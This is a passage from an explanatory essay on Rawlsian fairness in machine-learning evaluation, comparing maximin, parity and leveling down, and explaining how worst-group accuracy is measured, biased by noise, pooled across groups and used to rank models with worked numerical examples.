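| Model X | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 91.5% | 60% |
| X after leveling down | 60% | 60% | 0 | 60% | 60% |
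| X made worse for both groups | 55% | 55% | 0 | 55% | 55% |
| Model Y | 91% | 85% | 6 points | 90.4% | 85% |

Judged by parity alone, both damaged versions of X rank above Y, even though Y serves each group far better. Training can cause a milder form of this damage. If a developer penalizes the gap between groups but has too little data to improve results for group B, training can most easily reduce the penalty by adding errors for group A. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that many fairness measures in current use lead to leveling down, sometimes by making every group worse off.

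Maximin gives a developer no reason to do this. It ranks the version with 55% for both groups below X, and it treats the version with 60% for both as tied with X, because their worst-group accuracy is the same. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* therefore adds a requirement of Pareto efficiency, which rules out a model if another one is better for some group and worse for none. Leximin would also break the tie in favor of X, because it then compares the second-lowest scores, 95% and 60%.

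Maximin still permits something close to leveling down. Under maximin, a model with 61% accuracy on both groups beats X, although it gets 306 more answers wrong for group A and only one more right for group B. This is the same kind of trade-off as the penny against a billion dollars, and anyone who rejects parity because of leveling down should be uncomfortable with it.

Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up", which sets a minimum that every group must reach. The minimum could apply to precision, which is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, or to recall, the share of real positive cases that it finds. With a minimum accuracy of 80%, model Y passes and the other three models in the table fail. Rawls rejected this kind of minimum for incomes, and here too somebody has to choose the level. Once every group has reached the minimum, it requires no further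 improvement for group A.

Researchers sometimes confuse maximin with parity. Wang and colleagues say that Rawlsian fairness aims to help the least advantaged group, but their formula minimizes the variance in average utility across groups. If utility is accuracy, that variance is zero whether every group is at 60% or at 95%. The leveled-down X therefore ranks above Y under their formula, although Y is better under Rawls's principle.

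Parity has a place in Rawls's theory, under fair equality of opportunity. Buijsman therefore favors parity-based measures where an algorithm decides who gets a job or a university place. Even then, he wants developers to check whether the people they mean to help end up better off.

### The case for narrower gaps

Jørgensen and Søgaard, who study language technology, think maximin is too lenient because it leaves loopholes that let developers justify practices that widen inequality. Their claim that AI researchers have uniformly adopted Rawls's idea of fairness is an overstatement, since the standard measures that Hertweck and colleagues describe require equality between groups.

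One loophole is building first for early adopters. Jørgensen and Søgaard describe a Danish speech recognizer that a multinational company developed for a product aimed at young city dwellers. The company recorded people aged 20 to 30 in Denmark's largest cities, and the recognizer works well for young, urban Danes and terribly for others. Developers defend this approach by arguing that cheap experiments and quick feedback speed up progress, which will eventually reach everybody. Jørgensen and Søgaard see little evidence that it reaches everybody. Languages, markets and needs differ, so bringing a technology to new users takes more than collecting their data.

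Testing only on current users is another loophole. Even a random sample of a product's users will contain few older people if most users are young, and a group that doesn't use the product at all will have no score. Finally, maximin allows wide gaps between groups. It ranks a model with group accuracies of 99% and 61% above one with 65% and 60%.

Jørgensen and Søgaard prefer a principle from the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who held that each person has a right to an equal share of income and wealth, after allowing for differing needs and for what society requires to stay productive. Applied to AI, this principle would require equal or nearly equal performance for every group. They recognize that a system with equal scores can still be less useful to some groups. For example, a translation system may score the same for readers with and without dyslexia but produce text that is too hard for the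 dyslexic readers. They attribute this to the scoring method, which ignores how easy the text is to read.

Rawls has a good answer on early adopters because he requires that the least advantaged actually benefit, and a promise of later benefits is not enough. Otsuka explains that Rawls also rejects comparisons with whatever unequal situation people happen to be in, so a company can't defend its recognizer by saying that older Danes had nothing better before. Testing on current users is a sampling fault that would be just as misleading under a rule of equal accuracy.

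Rawls accepts wide gaps when they help the worst-off, but Jørgensen and Søgaard give three arguments that relative position matters more than absolute position in AI. They expect accuracy to improve quickly for people who use a technology, while groups it serves badly give up on it and disappear from the data developers collect. A small gap, they argue, would keep those groups in the data. However, people give up on a product because it fails them, and users in the worse-served group don't experience how well it works for others. If it is accurate enough for them, they have little reason to leave. The argument supports paying attention to the worst-off group's accuracy over several years, which a follower of Rawls should do anyway.

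Their argument about shortcuts is more persuasive. A model that rates film reviews may learn that "fast-paced" is praise because young reviewers use it that way, and then misread older reviewers. A large gap can be a sign of such a shortcut, and a model without it should be more accurate when its users change. The gap is therefore a useful warning, but that doesn't mean the goal should be to shrink it. A developer can close the gap by making the model less accurate for young reviewers, which leaves the shortcut in place, and, as noted earlier, some gaps have innocent causes.

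The remaining argument is that early adopters set everyone's expectations, so people in badly served groups will be disappointed when a product doesn't live up to its reviews. Publishing accuracy for each group would correct those expectations without giving anyone a worse product.

Relative position matters most where people compete. Suppose a writing assistant helps university applicants in group A much more than those in group B. If it improves only for group A, group B's applicants lose places even though its accuracy for them hasn't changed. Maximin can account for this harm if it is applied to people's chances of admission, but not if it is applied to accuracy. The example is therefore an objection to substituting accuracy for primary goods rather than to maximin itself.

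### Badly served people in well-served groups

A group's average can hide low accuracy for some individuals, just as a test's average can hide low accuracy for some groups. Suppose that the 900 people in group A each use model X many times. It gives 855 of them right answers 99% of the time and the other 45 only 19% of the time. The group's average is (855 × 99 + 45 × 19)/900 = 95%. Everyone in group B gets right answers 60% of the time. Under maximin over groups, all the effort goes to group B, and the 45 people with by far the worst service don't count as disadvantaged.

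Hertweck and colleagues make this objection to measures that maximize the average of the worst-off group. Rigobon describes such measures as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them. He thinks applying maximin to individuals is closer to the original position, because people behind the veil would then be ignorant of more than their group membership.

Individual maximin has its own problems. On most benchmarks each person contributes a single item, so an individual's accuracy is either 0% or 100%, and every model that makes any mistake has a lowest score of zero. Even with many items per person, one unusual case can decide the result. Hertweck and colleagues suggest using the average for the worst-off 5% of people. In the example, these 50 people are the 45 from group A and five from group B, and their average accuracy is about 23%.

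Rigobon offers a sliding scale between the average and the worst individual:

(1/λ) × ln[(e^(λℓ₁) + e^(λℓ₂) + … + e^(λℓₙ))/*n*].

λ determines how much extra weight large losses receive. When λ is close to zero, the formula gives the average loss, which is 8.5% in the example. With λ = 10 it gives about 50%, and as λ grows it approaches 81%, the loss of the 45 worst-served people. As with the weight in prioritarianism, somebody has to choose its value.

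Looking only at individuals can hide discrimination. Hertweck and colleagues imagine six workers with hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60, three of them from a marginalized group. In one arrangement the two groups alternate along the wage scale, and in the other the marginalized workers have the three lowest wages. Individual maximin ranks the arrangements equally because the lowest wage is €10 in both, but the marginalized group's average wage is €40 in the first and €20 in the second. An evaluator therefore needs both group scores and some measure of the worst-served individuals.

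### Measuring effects on the worst-off

Buijsman proposes keeping Rawls's concern for the worst-off but no longer treating accuracy as what matters. He would identify the worst-off people whom an algorithm affects, find out which of its outcomes changes their lives most, and use that outcome to choose which fairness measure to monitor. A developer should give up accuracy only as long as doing so makes these people better off in absolute terms.

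For loans, he thinks the most important outcome is the false positive, a loan to someone who can't repay it. An invented example shows how the more accurate model can be worse for applicants. Out of 100 poor applicants, 60 would repay a loan and 40 would default. Model 1 approves 50 of the 60 and 5 of the 40, so it makes 85 correct decisions. Model 2 approves 58 of the 60 and 12 of the 40, so it makes 86. If a default harms a borrower four times as much as an affordable loan helps, the net benefit is 50 − 4 × 5 = 30 units under model 1 and 58 − 4 × 12 = 10 under model 2.

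Buijsman applies the idea to Zou and Khern-am-nuai's study of mortgage applications, which compared a model trained in the standard way with one trained to reduce bias. The second model raised the number of approved Black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Their total loans would have risen from about $1.22 billion to $2.05 billion. But the false positive rate across all applicants rose by 362%, and the study doesn't show how many Black borrowers would have ended up in debt. Buijsman suspects they would have been worse off overall, because in simulations by other researchers, equal approval rates often led to enough defaults to hurt the group they were supposed to help. Without knowing what would have happened to the borrowers, nobody can say which model a follower of Rawls should choose.

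In medical diagnosis, he expects missed diagnoses to matter more than false alarms, because a false alarm usually leads to another test, while a missed cancer can delay treatment. He would accept somewhat fewer correct diagnoses overall if the worst-off received better care. He would also reject an algorithm that was 99% accurate for well-off patients and no better than chance for the worst-off, even if it made more correct diagnoses in total.

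The proposal restores much of what the first and third substitutions lose, but it requires information that a benchmark seldom contains. Buijsman concedes that developers can rarely predict how an algorithm will affect people's welfare in the long run. His chosen measure is also only a proxy for those effects. A bank could equalize false positive rates by refusing every loan, which would help no one. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, caution that a single measure can rarely capture a concept like fairness. Their example is a lottery for jobs, which would give all applicants the same chance but still seem unfair because it ignores their merits. They also acknowledge that Buijsman's original paper relied on Rawls's influence and didn't defend his theory.

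### Public services and consumer products

The analogy with Rawls is strongest for public services that people can't avoid. Suppose a government must choose X or Y to answer questions about welfare benefits. The benefits system is part of the basic structure, and a wrong answer can cost a claimant income, which is a primary good. Most claimants are poor, so the group with the lowest accuracy probably overlaps with the least advantaged. Claimants also can't take their claims to another government. A follower of Rawls therefore has good reason to prefer Y, even though X answers more questions correctly.

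The difference principle is too weak when a service controls access to something that everyone has an equal right to. If a system that checks voters' identities turns away more people from one group, that inequality isn't justified even if no other system would work better for the group. Rawls's first principle requires equal political liberties, so officials would have to offer those voters another way to prove who they are.

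The analogy is weak for consumer products with small stakes and real competition. If X and Y cost the same, people in group A can buy X and get 95% accuracy, and people in group B can buy Y and get 85%. If the developer of X replaced it with a copy of Y to move up a worst-group ranking, group A would lose 4 points and group B would gain nothing.

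## Choosing the groups and estimating the lowest score

A model's worst-group accuracy can depend greatly on which groups are chosen. Groups with few test items give imprecise scores, and the lowest of many imprecise scores is usually below the true worst-group accuracy.

### Attributes and their combinations

The simplest lists of groups use one attribute, such as age, sex, region or language. Language is convenient because the evaluator knows which language each item is in. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday common sense that over 350 researchers built by hand, covers 141 language varieties. One part has the same questions in 131 varieties, so readers can compare languages directly. The accuracy gap between languages on that part reaches 68%.

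People differ in several ways at once, so grouping them by only one attribute can misidentify the group with the lowest score.

| Group | People | Accuracy of V | Accuracy of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 400 | 95% | 78% |
| Younger women | 100 | 60% | 78% |
| Older men | 100 | 80% | 78% |
| Older women | 400 | 80% | 78% |

If the evaluator groups people by age, V averages 88% for younger people and 80% for older people, so its lowest score is 80%. If the groups are based on sex, V's lowest score is 76%, for women. If they combine age and sex, it is 60%, for younger women, even though V scores higher for younger people overall. W's lowest score is 78% in all three cases, so V ranks above W only when the groups are based on age alone.

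Dividing groups more finely can never raise the lowest score. A group's accuracy is the weighted average of its subgroups' accuracies, so at least one subgroup must score at or below it. Worst-group scores from benchmarks with different lists of groups are therefore not comparable.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, describe a model that predicts how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs. Its errors differed considerably between combinations of age and race, but the figures for age alone and race alone did not show these differences.

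Combining attributes soon produces groups with very few people. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients. Of the 2,689 women in the set, 620 are over 80, and only 6 are both over 80 and Hispanic. Two sexes, four age bands and four categories of race and ethnicity make 32 groups. Eight of these have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

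### Groups that include the correct answer

Many benchmarks define groups by combining an attribute with the correct answer, as CivilComments does with identities and toxicity. Another is Waterbirds, which places birds cut out of photographs on backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, so a model can learn to judge by the background and then make most of its mistakes on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. If the groups were just the two backgrounds, the waterbirds on land would be mixed in with the many landbirds on land, which the model gets right by the same shortcut. Scoring each of the four combinations of bird and background separately exposes the problem. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) trained a model in the standard way, and it got only 51% right in the worst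 of the four groups.

Splitting by the correct answer also reveals the problem with the earlier medical model that classified everyone as healthy. Its 90% accuracy splits into 100% for the healthy patients and 0% for the ill ones. But people can't tell in advance which of these groups they belong to, so the scores are more useful to a developer looking for faults than to a customer choosing a product. Each group's score is also based on fewer items than the overall accuracy, in this case 10 for the ill patients.

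### The worst subpopulation of a given size

Li and colleagues have the evaluator choose attributes, such as age, race and medical history, and a minimum share of the population, α, instead of a fixed list of groups. The method then looks for the worst performance over every subpopulation of at least that size, including ones nobody thought to list. They present this as an application of Rawls, with the model's loss as the thing to distribute.

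Let μ(z) be the model's average loss for people with attributes z. The worst subpopulation of size α is the share α of people with the highest μ(z), and the measure is their average loss. If each error counts as a loss of 1, recognizer V's worst subpopulation at α = 10% is the younger women, whose error rate is 40%. At α = 20%, it also includes an equal number of older people, whose error rate is 20%, so the average is 30%. At α = 100%, it is everyone, and the error rate is 16%. W's error rate is 22% for every α, which is lower than V's when α is below about 65%.

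Choosing α therefore means deciding how small a group can be and still count. For warfarin, Li and colleagues wanted reliable predictions for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest such group made up 5% of the data, so they set α at 5%. An evaluator can instead fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest α that satisfies it. If an error rate of 30% is acceptable, V passes for subpopulations of 20% or more.

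The difficulty is that a test never reveals μ(z), only whether the model was right on each item. The estimate therefore takes two steps:

1. On one part of the test data, the evaluator trains a second model to predict the first model's loss from the chosen attributes.
2. On the rest, the evaluator averages the highest predicted losses, up to a share α of the people.

Li, Namkoong and Xia's 2021 conference paper of the same title lacks the later version's correction for the second model's prediction errors. Both versions assume that the second model predicts well and that the chosen attributes include the ones that matter. If V's evaluator considers only age, no value of α will identify the younger women as a group.

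In warfarin data on 4,788 patients, the loss on the worst 5% was up to six times the average. Li and colleagues also compared four models that classify satellite images, all with an accuracy of about 60% on older images. One had the best average loss, but another did best on the worst-subpopulation measure. The latter was based on CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model got 56% right overall and 38% right in Africa, compared with 51–53% and 31–33% for the others. The model that did best on the worst-subpopulation measure therefore also did best on later images, but this was a single comparison, and researchers already knew that CLIP models cope well with unfamiliar data.

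### Missing demographic labels

An evaluator who doesn't know people's attributes can't sort them into groups. Wang and colleagues point out that European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, and that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau expects creditors to be fair without collecting applicants' race or sex. People may also prefer not to disclose this information. For example, only 14% of teenage users share their complete profiles on Meta.

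One solution is to infer the missing attribute from other data, such as a person's address. Errors in these inferences usually make the gap look smaller. Model X from the first example has 95% accuracy for the 900 people in group A and 60% for the 100 in group B. If a program guesses everyone's group and is right 90% of the time for both groups, it assigns 180 people to group B, 90 of whom belong to group A. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, X's accuracy for these 180 people is 77.5%, and the measured gap between the groups is about half the true gap.

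The error can also make a group look worse off than it is. This happens if the program recognizes only the members of group B who have strong accents, and X has most trouble with strong accents.

Sometimes evaluators can observe a different attribute that is closer to the cause of the errors. Wang and colleagues give the examples of skin type, which the Gender Shades audit used instead of race, and dialect, which may matter more than race for a toxicity classifier. Evaluators can also group items by content. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) used a clustering program to sort questions by similarity of wording when a dataset had no categories. The resulting groups are topics, though, and evaluators may learn little from them about which people get bad results.

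Group labels are easier to collect for a benchmark than for a product in use, because the benchmark's builders need them only for the people who supply the test items and can ask those people for consent. Some training methods work without group labels, but checking whether such a method helped a particular group still requires group labels in the test data.

### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose a benchmark has ten groups with 100 items each, and a model's true accuracy is 90% in every group, meaning that it would get 90% right if the evaluator had unlimited items. The score on 100 items will differ somewhat from 90% by chance. Its standard error, the typical size of this difference, is

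√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 points.

Each group's score is still right on average, but the lowest score tends to be one that came out too low by chance. For *m* groups with equal true accuracy, the expected lowest score is roughly the true accuracy minus *c* standard errors, where *c* is about 1.54 for 10 groups and 2.25 for 50. If every group's true accuracy is 90% and the standard error is 3 points, the expected lowest score is about 85.4% with 10 groups and 83.3% with 50.

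| Items per group | Standard error | Expected lowest of 10 groups | Expected lowest of 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 points | 85.4% | 83.3% |
| 400 | 1.5 points | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| 860 | 1.0 points | 88.4% | 87.7% |

Octadion and colleagues found this bias in their own results. Their models returned a set of possible labels for each image, and they adjusted the sets to include the right label 90% of the time in each of four groups. On Waterbirds, the rate in the lowest group averaged 86.6%. To check whether their method was at fault, they simulated a procedure that meets the 90% target exactly, with groups of the same sizes, and its lowest group averaged 87.0%. Most of the shortfall therefore came from taking the lowest of four noisy numbers. They recommend reporting the mean over groups alongside the minimum.

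Evaluators can run the same kind of check on accuracy. If a model averages 90% over ten groups of 100 items each and its lowest group score is 85%, that lowest score is about what one would expect from a model that is equally accurate on all ten groups.

The bias is small when one group is far below the rest, because that group almost always has the lowest score. It is largest when a model's true accuracy is the same in every group, and this difference can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 88% in all ten groups, while another has 95% in nine groups and 84% in the tenth. With 100 items per group, the first model's expected lowest score is 83.0% and the second's is 84.0%, so the first looks worse on average even though its true worst-group accuracy is four points higher.

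Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of the differences between groups, such as the highest score minus the lowest. They simulated tests of 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 equal groups. Every measure they tried overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. A developer might therefore conclude that a model treats languages less equally than ages only because the test has more languages (40) than age bands (15).

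### How many items a group needs

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. To know one group's accuracy to within 2 points when it is around 90%, the evaluator needs *n* items such that

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*) = 0.02,

which gives *n* ≈ 860. Fifty groups would need about 43,000 items. The requirement is higher for badly served groups, because chance variation is greatest near 50%. At a true accuracy of 60%, the same precision takes about 2,300 items.

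The calculation assumes the items are independent. The speech data that Herlihy and colleagues used contain 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers, and a recognizer that gets one of a speaker's recordings wrong will probably get others wrong too. Suppose a group has 860 recordings, 43 from each of 20 speakers, and errors on recordings by the same speaker have a correlation of 0.1. The recordings then carry about as much information as 860 / (1 + 42 × 0.1) ≈ 165 independent ones.

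The usual formula is also unreliable for small groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that error bars based on the normal distribution are usually far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model gets 10 out of 10 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's true accuracy were certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, which covers the true accuracies reasonably compatible with the result, runs from 72% to 100%.

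### Worst-group scores near zero

Image datasets such as Waterbirds have only a few groups, so researchers can't use them to study what happens when there are dozens. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger collection, based on 12 sets of photographs of subjects such as birds, airplanes and textures. Each set has 20 classes, and software redrew each photograph in 20 visual styles. Each combination of class and style is a group, which makes 400 groups per set and 4,800 in all.

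The fairness experiments used *K* classes and *K* styles, which gives *K*² groups, with *K* ranging from 2 to 12. In the training data, each class appeared mostly in one style, so a model could learn to use style as a shortcut for predicting the class. The test data had equal numbers of examples in every style.

On the airplane and texture sets, worst-group accuracy fell to zero or nearly zero as the number of groups *K* grew, although average accuracy stayed relatively high. For one training method on the textures, worst-group accuracy fell from 54% with 4 groups to 33% with 16 and 4% with 64. At that point nearly every model scores about equally badly, so the score is no longer useful for choosing between them.

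Mussard and colleagues explain the fall partly by statistics. They estimate the expected minimum as μ − σ√(2 ln *K*²), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the groups' accuracies, so it falls as *K* grows. The formula is an approximation for many groups and overstates the drop when there are few. For ten groups of 100 items at 90% accuracy, it gives an expected minimum of 83.6% instead of the correct 85.4%.

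Noise can explain much of the fall on the textures, where each group had at most about 36 test images. If a model's true accuracy were 50% in all 64 groups, its lowest score would still be only about 30%. But the formula's σ also includes real differences between groups, and with 64 groups the model is more likely to really fail on one of them. The task also became harder, because the model had to choose among eight classes instead of two. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the fall was measurement error.

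The scores did not fall everywhere. On the birds, worst-group accuracy was 84% with 4 groups, 94% with 16 and 84% with 64.

Mussard and colleagues propose averaging the *M* lowest group scores, which they call top-*M* worst-group accuracy. They use it to choose training settings, such as the learning rate, but still judge the finished model by its single worst group. With 64 groups, choosing settings by the three lowest scores gave the best final worst-group accuracy on five of six datasets. It beat choosing by the single lowest score by 10 points on the bird dataset and 7 on the plant dataset, but some of the other gains were within the margin of error. The single lowest score was so noisy that choosing by average accuracy beat it on four datasets. With 16 groups, choosing by the three lowest scores was best on only two of the six datasets.

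Averaging the lowest few scores reduces the downward bias but doesn't remove it. If true accuracy is 90% in each of ten groups, and each group has 100 items, the expected average of the three lowest scores is 86.8%. This average could also serve as a ranking rule, but it no longer estimates how the worst-off group fares, because it includes other groups that may be doing much better.

### Minimum sizes and intervals

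The easiest way to avoid noisy scores is to leave out small groups. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for this kind of analysis, lets the user set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes to combine. A minimum of 25 patients would remove nearly half of the 32 groups in the diabetes data. Leaving groups out is harmless only if they do no worse than the ones that remain, which nobody can check without data on them. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalize already marginalized people. Merging small groups into an "other" category has a similar problem, because they may have little in common.

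Another remedy is to keep every group and report how uncertain the lowest score is. An ordinary 95% interval is not enough, because it ignores that the evaluator picked the group for its low score. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) demonstrates this with simulated drug trials. The standard 95% interval contained the true effect in 95% of trials for a subgroup chosen in advance, but in only 81% for whichever subgroup looked worst. The subgroup that looked worst was actually the worst in only about half of the trials. In simulations of a similar selection problem, *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) found that unadjusted 95% bounds held 87–92% of the time. A correction by the statisticians Guo and He raised this to 95–97%.

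A simple interval for the lowest true accuracy takes three steps:

1. Divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of groups. With ten groups, each interval may miss 0.5% of the time.
2. Calculate a 99.5% interval for every group.
3. Take the lowest of the ten lower limits and the lowest of the ten upper limits. The lowest true accuracy lies between them with at least 95% confidence.

If the lowest score is 85 out of 100 and the other groups are the same size, the Wilson method gives a range of about 72% to 92%. This range includes 90%, so the result is compatible with a model that is equally accurate for every group. The procedure assumes nothing about how the groups are related, but it requires independent items and a large test. To estimate all 50 groups' accuracies to within 2 points simultaneously, an evaluator would need about 2,400 items per group instead of 860.

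Even a statistically significant result should be interpreted cautiously when the group is small. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) presents an audit method for clinical AI and reports that its power to detect real differences fell sharply as subgroups became more specific. The method's significance test was also poorly calibrated for very small subgroups.

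### Pooling information across groups

An evaluator with only ten items from a group can still make a reasonable guess from the model's results on similar groups. Fogliato and colleagues do this with a method called empirical Bayes, which combines the group's own score with a prediction based on the other groups:

estimate = *w* × own score + (1 − *w*) × prediction, with *w* = A / (A + σ²).

Here σ² is the variance of the group's own score due to chance, and A measures how far true scores typically are from the predictions. Suppose the prediction for a group is 88%, the group's own score is 60%, and true scores typically differ from predictions by 5 points.

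| Items in the group | Weight on its own score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 85.4% |
| 100 | 51% | 73.7% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 62.5% |

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on four small language models and a range of question-answering datasets. They drew 1,000 small samples from each dataset and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On average, the method's squared error was 30% lower than with the groups' own scores and 20% lower than with the predictions alone. Its confidence intervals were about 20% narrower, and most contained the true value at least 90% of the time, somewhat below the intended 95%.

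These averages cover all groups, but the method is least reliable for small groups whose true accuracy is low, the ones a worst-group score is meant to find. If the group with ten items really has an accuracy of 60%, an estimate of 85.4% hides the model's poor performance on it. Pooling assumes that an unusually low score in a small group is mostly due to chance. That is usually reasonable, but it is wrong for a group that is unlike the others, so an evaluator should also publish the group's own score and size.

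Herlihy and colleagues use the structure of combined attributes. A low score for older Hispanic women might reflect a general problem with older patients, about which the test has plenty of data. Their method, structured regression, works as follows:

1. Calculate the ordinary score Zₐ for each group *a*.
2. Estimate how much each score varies by chance. They assume that this variance is σ²/nₐ, where nₐ is the group's size and σ² is the same for all groups.
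3. Describe each group by a list of features φₐ. In the diabetes data there are 10 for single attributes, such as being Hispanic, 32 that each mark one particular combination, and 7 for other facts, such as the number of earlier hospital stays.
4. Find the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimize

   sum over groups of (θ₀ + θ·φₐ − Zₐ)² / σₐ² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of θ),

   where σₐ² is the variance from step 2.
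5. Choose λ by testing how well different values predict data left out of the fit.

The method returns the original scores when λ is zero and gives every group the same estimate when λ is very large. For values in between, the penalty removes most of the features, so a combination keeps its own adjustment only if the data clearly support it.

To test the method, the researchers repeatedly drew 5,000 patients from a set of 73,988 hospital admissions and compared the estimates with the results for the full set. Structured regression was much more accurate than the ordinary scores, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein estimator, an older method that pulls all scores toward their average, did about as well. But structured regression also produced confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about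 as often as they should.

The method works best when most differences come from single attributes and few combinations of attributes have an effect of their own. Younger women are one such combination in the example of recognizer V, and with only a handful of them in the test, the penalty could erase their adjustment. Assuming a common σ² is also only a rough approximation for accuracy, because the variance of a single answer is five times as large at 60% accuracy as at 95%. Herlihy and colleagues note that using the wrong variance makes the estimates less precise, but that they still approach the true values as the groups grow.

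*DEPART* (2026) applies pooling to languages. It jointly models the accuracy of several language models on several benchmarks, because many combinations of language and benchmark have only one result. It then estimates how much of the variation comes from the language itself, from a particular model's weakness in that language, and from a particular benchmark in that language. A low score on a single badly translated test should then count for less than low scores across many tests.

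### Correcting the measured spread

Lum and colleagues had no formula for the bias in the highest or lowest score, so they directly correct the bias in the variance between groups instead. The expected variance of the measured scores is the true variance between groups plus the average variance due to chance. In the example of ten groups with 100 items each and a true accuracy of 90%, the true variance is zero, but the measured scores have an expected variance of 9 squared points, the square of the 3-point standard error. Subtracting an estimate of this chance variance from the measured variance gives an estimate of the true variance that is right on average.

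The corrected number still needs a confidence interval, but the bootstrap, a standard way to get one, fails here. The bootstrap draws many random samples from the existing data, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result for each one. The existing scores already contain chance variation, and resampling adds more. For *n* items with a true accuracy of *p*, this raises the variance due to chance from *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* to nearly twice that. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the larger amount from each bootstrap result and call this a double correction.

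They tested this with 100 simulated groups averaging 50 people each. The uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true variance in at most 15% of simulations, and in none when all groups had the same true accuracy. With the double correction, the intervals contained it in 93% to almost 100% of simulations.

The correction changed the conclusion on a dataset of 48,842 US census records, from which a model had to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners whom the model correctly identified seemed to vary significantly by race and by age before the correction, but the intervals for this variation included zero afterward.

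The method assumes that the evaluator can estimate each group's standard error well, which is hard for the smallest groups. It also measures only the overall spread, so it doesn't identify the worst group or show how badly that group does. An evaluator can use it as a first check on whether the lowest score reflects any real variation between groups. But an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the model serves the groups equally well. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups in how often the diabetes model missed patients who were later readmitted, and they concluded that the sample was too small to tell.

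## Ranking models by their worst results

Ranking models from a table of group scores requires choosing a rule. Adding a model Z to the earlier example shows how much the rule matters. Z has 99% accuracy on the 900 items from group A and 80% on the 100 items from group B. It is better than X for both groups. Compared with Y, it is 8 points better for group A and 5 points worse for group B.

### Seven rules applied to one table

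In the formulas below, aᵢ is a model's accuracy on group *i*, eᵢ = 1 − aᵢ is its error rate, nᵢ is the number of items in the group, and *m* is the number of groups. a₍₁₎, a₍₂₎ and so on are the accuracies sorted from lowest to highest.

| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size-weighted average | (n₁a₁ + … + nₘaₘ) / (n₁ + … + nₘ) | 91.5% | 90.4% | 97.1% | Z, X, Y |
| Equal-weighted average | (a₁ + … + aₘ) / *m* | 77.5% | 88.0% | 89.5% | Z, Y, X |
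| Minimum | a₍₁₎ | 60% | 85% | 80% | Y, Z, X |
| Leximin | compare a₍₁₎, then a₍₂₎ if tied, and so on | 60, 95 | 85, 91 | 80, 99 | Y, Z, X |
| Mean of the lowest *k* | (a₍₁₎ + … + a₍ₖ₎) / *k*, here with *k* = 1 | 60% | 85% | 80% | Y, Z, X |
| Worst-to-best ratio of errors | largest eᵢ / smallest eᵢ | 8.0 | 1.7 | 20.0 | Y, X, Z |
| Worst error over geometric mean | largest eᵢ / (e₁ × … × eₘ)^(1/*m*) | 2.8 | 1.3 | 4.5 | Y, X, Z |

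Z has the best result on both averages, but Y has a better minimum. The equal-weighted average counts a small group as much as a large one, which puts Y ahead of X, but it still lets a gain for one group offset an equal loss for the other. With only two groups, the mean of the lowest *k* duplicates these measures, since *k* = 1 gives the minimum and *k* = 2 gives the equal-weighted average. Both ratios rank Z last, behind a model that performs worse on both groups.

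### What preferring Y to Z commits one to

Z gets 971 items right and Y gets 904. Choosing Y over Z means giving up 72 right answers for group A to gain 5 for group B. Y has the higher weighted total only if each right answer for group B counts more than 72/5 = 14.4 times as much as one for group A.

Choosing Y over X requires a much smaller weight on group B. Y has 36 fewer right answers than X for group A and 25 more for group B, so any weight above 1.44 favors Y. Most people who care at all about the worse-served group will therefore prefer Y to X, and they can do so without accepting maximin. A prioritarian with a weight of 2 ranks Z first, then Y, then X. So does someone who requires at least 80% accuracy for every group and then picks the highest average.

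Maximin has no such threshold. Y would still rank above Z if Z scored 100% for group A and 84% for group B, or if group A had nine million members and group B had a hundred. A defender of maximin can point out that Z fails group B one time in five, while Y's 9% error rate for group A may be tolerable. That argument is reasonable when mistakes do serious harm and group B is badly off in other ways, but maximin ranks Y first whether or not those conditions hold. A five-point difference on 100 items is also well within chance variation, so a leaderboard could get the order of Y and Z wrong even by the maximin standard.

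### Between the average and the minimum

The equal-weighted average, the minimum and the mean of the lowest *k* all belong to one family, the ordered weighted averages. These attach weights to positions in the sorted list instead of to particular groups:

score = w₁a₍₁₎ + w₂a₍₂₎ + … + wₘa₍ₘ₎, with weights that add up to 1.

Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, describe each member of the family by its pessimism,

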